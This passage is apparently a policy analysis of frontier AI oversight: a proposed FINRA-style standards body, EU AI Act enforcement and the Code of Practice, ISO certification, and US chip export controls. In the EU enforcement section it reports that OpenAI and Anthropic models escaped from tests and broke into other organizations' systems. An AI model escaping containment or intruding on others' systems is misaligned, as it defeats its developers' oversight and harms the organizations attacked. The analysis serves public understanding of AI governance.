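A permanent organization could write common standards for all the developers. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American securities brokers.

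Lawyers call FINRA a self-regulatory organization, but it depends on government power at almost every step, and its members have much less freedom than the name suggests. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects their records and can fine or expel them. The SEC must approve most changes to those rules, usually after inviting public comment, and it can inspect FINRA. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

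Under Hassabis's plan, a standards body would set benchmark scores that define a frontier model. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on security tests. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write them without the developers' help. Once the assessment had been shown to work, any frontier model, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States. The body would then decide which models to test, what to measure and what counts as passing, and the government would penalize violations.

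The administration took up the idea within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan partly answered developers' complaints about the government's improvised interventions in June. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

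Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are going ahead with their own standards organization without government oversight. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would write standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. These standards could fill the largest gap in the accord by giving auditors something to apply other than each company's own rules.

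| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as Stan reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Nobody |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | Federal oversight, details open | No government body |
| Who sits on the board | More public governors than industry ones | Independent experts and open-source representatives, among others | Not announced |
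| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |
| Appeal to a public body | To the SEC, then the courts | Not specified | None announced |

The Standards Authority would copy FINRA's form without the supervision that makes FINRA work. If it failed a member's model, the company could resign and release the model anyway. Embarrassment might deter a company whose customers care about safety, and large customers or insurers could insist on membership. But the pressure would be weakest on a developer already willing to be seen as reckless.

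Adding supervision would almost certainly take an act of Congress, because no federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organization for AI developers and oversee it. Fortune (2026) reports that only the SEC has such authority in any industry, which is slightly too strong because the futures regulator oversees a similar body. An executive order could encourage companies to join a self-regulatory organization but could not give it FINRA's powers.

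*Move Fast and Delegate Things*, by University of Texas law professor Kevin Frazier, examines whether even Congress could create such a body. Its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Courts have generally let private organizations help with regulation if a public agency can overrule them. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A body with power to keep a model off the market would need at least as much supervision.

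A purely voluntary body avoids most of that problem but creates another under competition law. Hassabis suggests that his organization could coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough. Without public supervision, an agreement among three leading competitors to delay their products would invite an antitrust lawsuit, even if their reasons were good. The companies therefore have a selfish reason to want a government supervisor, which may help explain why they first asked for one.

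A month before Hassabis's proposal, Amodei had suggested a different model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to SiliconANGLE. A government agency like the FAA would have clearer authority, but it would still depend on industry. The FAA lets approved employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its checking, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

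### Knowledge, speed and conflicts of interest

Developers know far more than governments about how their models work and where they fail. Frazier argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the dangers of advanced models or judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Companies also pay much better than governments, so experts have concentrated in the private sector. An official who has never trained a frontier model may write a test that a developer can pass without making its models safer.

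Industry can also act faster than Congress or a regulator. An industry body that can replace its tests every quarter has an advantage over an agency that must consult the public on each change.

Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, rather than a regulator under White House control. The June directive against Fable 5 is a good example for his case. But his argument supports independence from companies as much as from the president, and the Standards Authority would so far be independent only of the president.

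The argument that developers should set standards because of their knowledge is strongest for testing methods. Developers know which prompts draw out a dangerous ability and how many attempts a fair test needs. But they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept, and they have a financial interest in the answer. Speed is also a weaker argument for self-regulation when each company writes its own rules, because a company can meet a deadline for internal standards by writing down what it already does.

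Payment can distort a standard even if everyone involved is honest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, and an issuer that could choose between several agencies didn't have to bribe one. The Council on Foreign Relations considers these payments the closest analogy to AI developers funding their own evaluators.

Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and any competent auditor has an 80% chance of noticing. If the company has to publish the opinion of one auditor chosen at random, it gets a mistaken approval 20% of the time. If it can privately consult three and publish the most favourable opinion, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This assumes that the auditors err independently. If they all overlook the same things, consulting several helps the company less. Nothing in the published commitments prevents this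 practice. An organization that assigned auditors to companies would largely solve the problem, even if the companies still paid for the audits. An easier remedy is to make each company disclose every auditor it consulted.

The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, which every evaluator could use, but not for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". This would protect the pass mark from company influence fairly well, but someone would have to find neutral funding for the definitions. Congress gives CAISI little money, and a foundation whose wealth comes from AI shares would reintroduce the conflict of interest in another form.

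FINRA addresses this problem by having public members outnumber industry members on its board. That helps, although the Council warns that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. With only three founding companies, the Standards Authority would also lack the diversity of an organization with thousands of members. If two of the three had the same weakness in their models, they could outvote the one that wanted to test for it.

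Companies may also fail to test for dangers that matter to other people. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects companies left to themselves to focus on AI that develops itself, on cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and on whether their systems remain under control. National security agencies would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. He would give government laboratories and public-interest groups a formal way to propose tests and the right to appeal rejections to a government overseer.

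Smaller companies have a different complaint, because a review costs roughly the same however large the developer is. If a review costs $3 million in staff time and computing, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $30 million. Established companies could therefore sincerely support an expensive test and still benefit from the damage it does to newcomers.

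Hassabis answers this by exempting models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would protect most small developers, but not the few that most threaten the large ones. A start-up would have to submit its first frontier model before release to an organization funded by its main competitors. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board, which should make the rules fairer. The start-up would also need assurance that reviewers won't pass on what they learn, for example through a ban on reviewers taking jobs at rival developers for a year or two.

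The strongest criticism of self-regulation would apply even without these design flaws. In the Roosevelt Institute article *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. This view fits FINRA's history better than the companies' current plan does. A sensible division would have an industry body write and update test methods, and a public agency approve the pass marks, assign the auditors and hold the power to order a company to stop. The companies could set up their part before Congress acts, provided they did not later use it to argue that Congress need not act.

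Foreign governments would have less say than American ones under any of these arrangements. Hassabis hopes a US body would be the starting point for shared international standards. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American, industry-funded organization judge those standards. Nguyen would quickly give allies such as Britain's AI Security Institute a forum for comments. If three leading American developers all build their procedures around one test, a regulator elsewhere will find it hard to insist on another. Those companies would also decide whether to correct any mistake in the test that Britain pointed out through the forum.

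## European Union law and the standards committees behind it

The European Union can impose a test on OpenAI or Google without their agreement because both companies want European customers. The AI Act requires any developer that offers a highly capable model in the EU to evaluate it and report to the European Commission, even if the developer trained the model elsewhere.

Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU. If it refuses to test a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw the model. Withdrawal could cost it much of the 20%, so it should accept any test that costs less than that. The fine alone is a weaker threat, because a company in a close race might lose more than 3% of its revenue by delaying a launch and would then be better off paying the fine.

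### Which models developers have to test

Under Article 51, a model normally counts as posing systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations or if the Commission designates it. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the training threshold or of learning that it will. A company usually decides how much computing power to use before it starts training, so the notice can be due before the model exists. The Commission can reject a developer's evidence for an exemption, and a developer must wait six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reconsider it.

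Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models more widely. Developers must keep technical documentation that covers how they tested a model and what they found, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attackers.

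The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but few existed when legislators passed the Act in 2024, and the Act neither names any nor sets a pass mark. Article 56 fills part of this gap by having the Commission's AI Office encourage codes of practice, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard is available.

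### What the Commission can enforce now

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For models released before the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. For newer models, the Commission has had all the powers in the table since 2 August 2026.

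| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluate the model, itself or through experts it appoints (Article 92) | When the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Require the developer to reduce a risk (Article 93) | When an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" |
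| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | When it breaks the rules, misleads officials or refuses access, intentionally or through negligence |

The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million, so it applies to the large developers. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

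*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the AI Act contains no licensing step, so a developer can launch a model during an evaluation unless the Commission restricts it. Starting an evaluation also takes time, because officials must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to make compliance easier. It kept the August enforcement date for general-purpose models. Its main delay was for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, whose deadlines moved to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

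CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This is the more important change for frontier developers. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so under the Act OpenAI answers to one office in Brussels for both the product and the models, rather than to a different authority in each member state. This makes it easier to trace a fault in a product back to the model, but it also gives a small office more work.

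### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

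The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, similar to the one California's SB 53 requires. The framework has to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the company's models have not reached, and forecast when they will reach it. It also has to set trigger points for quick tests during development, for example after a certain amount of training.

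For each model, the company then works out how the model could cause serious harm, tests it, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Every signatory has to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company may continue with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The company therefore sets its own pass mark, as in California, but with less freedom. The Code requires a safety margin in case tests miss some of a model's abilities or someone gets round its safeguards. The AI Office also receives the unredacted framework. Because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks, a company that followed a very lenient framework could still breach the Act. California's Attorney General has no similar way to challenge a framework for being too weak.

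Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model before release, in addition to the company's own team. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. It must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would make it more dangerous.
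- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and could not find any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models should rarely help a developer at the frontier, whose new models usually score higher than its old ones. The exception for a failed search is more worrying, because its scope depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office plans to score evaluators on their expertise and their managerial, financial and operational independence from developers. It discussed the plan with 19 organizations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026. Strict scoring would make evaluations more credible but leave fewer qualified evaluators, so more developers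 could truthfully say they had found none. The AI Office could avoid this by publishing a list of available evaluators that meet its criteria.

After release, signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most advanced version of the model, including variants with very few safeguards. Signatories may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the Code's conditions, and must normally let evaluators publish within 30 business days. Anthropic's redactions in METR's study show why a right to publish is useful. But the Code allows longer delays when publication would itself raise a systemic risk, and a developer could interpret that exception too broadly.

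### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the supervisors very cooperative until then and thinks they now expect companies to have their paperwork ready. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. There were more than thirty recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis. The Commission did not publish the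 full list.

The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests also covered external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

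By early December both companies had replied and the Commission was assessing their answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier cited the Commission's strongest power, saying it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases".

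The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed for two-year terms (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, June 2026). Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The panel helped write the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, covering every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

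The panel can also issue a formal alert about a model by simple majority (31 votes if all 60 members take part). The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert lets the Commission demand information, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk. An alert could therefore bring a dangerous model under the systemic-risk rules even if it was trained with too little compute to reach the threshold. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

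This gives people outside the Commission a way to press for action on a model that officials have overlooked or would prefer to leave alone. The Commission still decides how to respond to an alert. Ignoring 31 experts it appointed would be awkward, but the Act does not require the Commission to follow them.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The summer's incidents may be a poor test case for the Commission because they happened before release. As Huxiu notes, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's duties also fall on a company that places a model on the market. A developer can therefore argue that the Act did not require it to evaluate a model it was still testing.

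The Commission can answer that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development, release and use. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports this reading, since signatories promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. Euractiv reported that OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, although a cautious company might do that without accepting that the Act required it.

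The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so the models' escape is hard to classify as such testing, even though they reached the real world.

The companies seem to have the better argument if the model was purely a research project that they never meant to sell. The Commission's case is stronger if the escaped model was an early version of a model later sold in Europe, or shared much of its training with one. An honest risk assessment of the commercial model would then have had to mention that a closely related model had escaped and hacked another company.

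The point at which legal duties begin also matters for safety. Huxiu's analysis cites security experts who found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let the training continue. Duties that begin at release would have come too late. The EU could amend the Act to cover internal testing explicitly. Illinois has partly moved in this direction with a law that names development as a trigger, though Huxiu's analysis notes that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin with deployment.

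### From law to technical standard

A formal European standard could eventually replace the Code. The Commission starts the process by sending a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. CENELEC covers electrical technology, and CEN covers most other subjects. They share a committee on AI, called Joint Technical Committee 21. National bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send experts who may work for companies, universities or consumer groups. The committee agrees on a draft, the public comments on it, and the national bodies vote.

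The Commission then checks the text against its request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

If a standard set 200 attempts per hacking task for testing a model, and a developer followed it, an official who thought the test needed 2,000 attempts would have to show that the developer had broken the law despite following the standard. The Code creates no such presumption of compliance, so today the official could ask for a longer test. A standard would give developers more certainty but leave the AI Office less free to raise its demands as models improve.

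A 2022 amendment to EU law reserves the main decisions on requested standards for national bodies from the EU and its closest partners. An American developer can still send engineers to the committee through a European subsidiary, and those engineers may well know more about the subject than the other members. But they cannot outvote the national bodies, which gives European governments and companies more protection than they would have in an industry group like the planned Standards Authority.

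No standard of this kind has replaced the Code for frontier models. In 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, but not for the evaluation of general-purpose models. In December 2026, Mätzler still described only two options for developers of general-purpose models: signing the Code or complying with its three chapters in another way.

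Even the standards for high-risk systems are late. The committee was supposed to finish them in 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, cites the delay as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, according to a Council of the European Union document. A slow committee can in effect postpone a law that depends on it for technical details. The duties on frontier models avoided this problem because the Code was ready within a year of the Act's entry into force.

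A frontier standard would also be harder to write. Testers still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities, and a biology test that took three years to agree on would probably be too easy by the time it was published. A standard for how to run and report a test would last longer if it left the test questions to a body that can change them every few months. If the committees cannot produce an adequate standard, the Commission can write its own common specifications under Article 41.

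### What an ISO certificate covers

European committees often start from international standards. For AI, these come mainly from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. Each participating country has one vote through its national standards body, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as that of the United States or China. A draft standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. ISO normally allows up to three years to develop a standard.

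The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organization controls its work with AI. It suits a bank that buys a chatbot as well as a company that trains one. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify these management systems, including the competence of their auditors.

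Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, which was far better at finding software vulnerabilities than any model the company had when it was certified. Such certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year, and don't lapse when a company trains a more dangerous model. An auditor would check whether Anthropic had assessed the risks of Mythos, whether the right people had approved its release, and whether staff had dealt with any problems they found, but would not measure how well Mythos could hack. Anthropic could therefore have kept its certificate even if its own test had badly underestimated the model, as long as it had followed its procedures.

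The certificate still has some value, since a company that cannot say who approved a release probably doesn't test its models carefully either. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice similarly requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for meeting this requirement and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. The checklist is only advice, but a developer facing an investigation would have good reason to follow it. The Code also requires developers to test the model itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets no tests for dangerous abilities.

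An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The ISO standard lets an organization judge risks largely against its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. Joint Technical Committee 21 has therefore drafted a separate European standard on quality management for high-risk systems.

### Foreign models and binding law

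Most models subject to Article 55 come from American or Chinese companies. The EU may learn that such a model is coming well before it learns what the model can do. Suppose a developer that has signed the Code notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027 that a planned model will exceed the threshold, and releases it on 1 September. The developer must settle its safety framework within four weeks, by 29 March, but its report on the finished model, including test results, isn't due until the day of release. If it supplies an interim report by then, it can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, on 22 September.

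The EU has no equivalent of the early access that American officials can get under Executive Order 14409, and it has little control over models that developers withhold from Europe. The Commission could ask signatories to submit their reports a month before release, and developers that already give Washington early access would find it hard to claim they couldn't. They might reasonably worry about leaks, since a second government would hold the same secrets.

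Placing evaluators inside companies during training, as Anthropic has proposed for independent organizations, would help more. The AI Office has begun to ask experts about "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, but the United States would have to accept European evaluators in its most sensitive laboratories. EU officials cannot assume it would do so after the June 2026 ban on foreign users.

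The Commission also lacks staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that found only about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. It also found that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, because doing so could be costly if other countries did not follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

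More money could fix the staffing problem fairly quickly, and the EU's binding law gives it advantages that would take other jurisdictions years to build. Unlike the American framework, the AI Act and the Code are public, and a new Commission president could not cancel the Act on taking office. But legislators can delay parts of the Act when companies and governments complain, as the Digital Omnibus shows.

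The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence so far that legal force makes a difference. When the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, it could demand better ones, and both companies replied. The American framework gives officials no formal next step in that situation. The EU has not yet shown that it can judge the answers well, or that it would withdraw a popular model over the objections of European users and the US government.

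If the Commission opens formal investigations, the companies will probably invoke the research exemption, and the Court of Justice may have to decide whether it applies. A ruling for the Commission would give European officials a say in how American laboratories contain and test unreleased models. If the companies won, the EU would have to amend the Act to gain that power. Such cases often take years, but in the meantime officials could still ask about an escaped model when its developer brings a close successor to the European market.

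## Export controls and verification built into chips

A government can also attach conditions to the chips that developers need to build their models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to send them abroad, even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, because the factory uses American technology. BIS can reserve licences for sales to buyers that guard their data centres, report who their customers are or let inspectors in.

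The conditions a buyer will accept on a chip sale depend on its alternatives. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia expects to earn $10 billion from a data centre with Nvidia chips and $7 billion from one with the best chips it could get elsewhere. It should accept conditions that cost it less than $3 billion. If a Chinese manufacturer improves its chips enough that the second data centre would earn $9 billion, BIS can only impose conditions that cost the company less than $1 billion. BIS also loses much of its bargaining power once the chips are delivered, unless the buyer will want more later.

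Checks on chips and data centres do not test the models trained there. An inspector might confirm that 10,000 chips are where the owner said they would be and that no customer has links to an army, but this would not show whether a model trained there could help a novice make a pathogen. A state that controls chips gains power over model testing only if it makes a test a condition of the licence and can withhold further chips from anyone who refuses.

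The United States has not used its chip licences this way. It came closest with the June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which applied export powers to the models themselves. Officials lifted the directive after CAISI tested the new safeguards.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to govern AI through chips was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it days before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including India and the United Arab Emirates, each faced a cap equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.

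A company could avoid the cap if BIS approved it in advance as a trusted operator. BIS had already started such a scheme for data centres in October 2024 with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Operators had to meet American requirements for physical security and cybersecurity. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies with global approval also had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. A data centre in Riyadh could therefore have followed detailed American security rules without any change in Saudi law.

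The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's, but exempted open-weight models. A model's training compute and destination determined whether it needed a licence, so even this part of the rule did not require anyone to test what the model could do.

Industry and US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign company that had rebuilt its security to qualify for more chips would have gained little from doing so, and may be slower to invest in meeting the next American standard.

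### Chip sales to China, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets limits on speed and memory that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders and that China gets no more than half as much of a product as US customers. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security, explain how the buyer will keep out military users, and list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

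An independent laboratory must then test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory must be headquartered and do the testing in the United States, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. This is a fairly complete verification standard, with a defined measurement, a pass mark, a qualified checker and a consequence for failure. But it applies to chips rather than AI models, and the laboratory only has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed.

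One licence condition does affect models. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither the buyer nor its customers may transfer weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence without BIS's approval. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing the weights of a model trained on the rented chips. The restriction would apply regardless of whether, or how thoroughly, the developer had tested the model.

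These conditions have had little chance to work. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but U.S. records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Until recently a Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting chips in another country, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed this exception by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries.

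BIS defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, of which a training run might use 40%. At that rate, 760 chips would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to run many models, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

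The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and restores earlier requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf states. In the five newly added countries, qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt, although the exporter must report the sale. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a licence when an American competitor in Malaysia does not. The exemption favours American companies and gives BIS fewer foreign operators to supervise.

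In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The department did not mention any tests of models in its announcement.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to BIS. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a thing. The specialists who have to enforce the rule may find problems they could have fixed in a draft.

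The American AI Exports Program uses incentives instead of restrictions. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to promote packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and if the Commerce Department selects a proposal, it can get help such as government loans and diplomatic support. Exporters still have to follow the ordinary licensing rules. The order also requires each package to include measures to secure its models, but it does not require tests for dangerous abilities. The program could still spread American testing practices indirectly, because a government that bought a whole package would be using models that American developers had already tested in their own way.

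### Chips that report their location

A licence cannot stop a buyer from moving chips after they arrive. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted. By 8 December 2026, the House's annual defence bill included this act and two other chip bills, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century. Another of the three chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

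Regular inspections or statements from companies could be enough to comply with the Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), so not every chip would necessarily have to report its location. The strictest option is for a chip to answer a signal from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds.

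Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The main weakness is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. For instance, a smuggler could leave a small device containing the key in Singapore and take the chip to Shanghai.

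The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require such a mechanism, and would accept "periodic" inspection as one method. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company that knew the inspection date could prepare for it. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the practical point is sound. The Commerce Department could fix much of this problem by writing rules that require inspections at short notice.

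The table lists the closest that each of these measures comes to a rule on models. None of them requires a model test.

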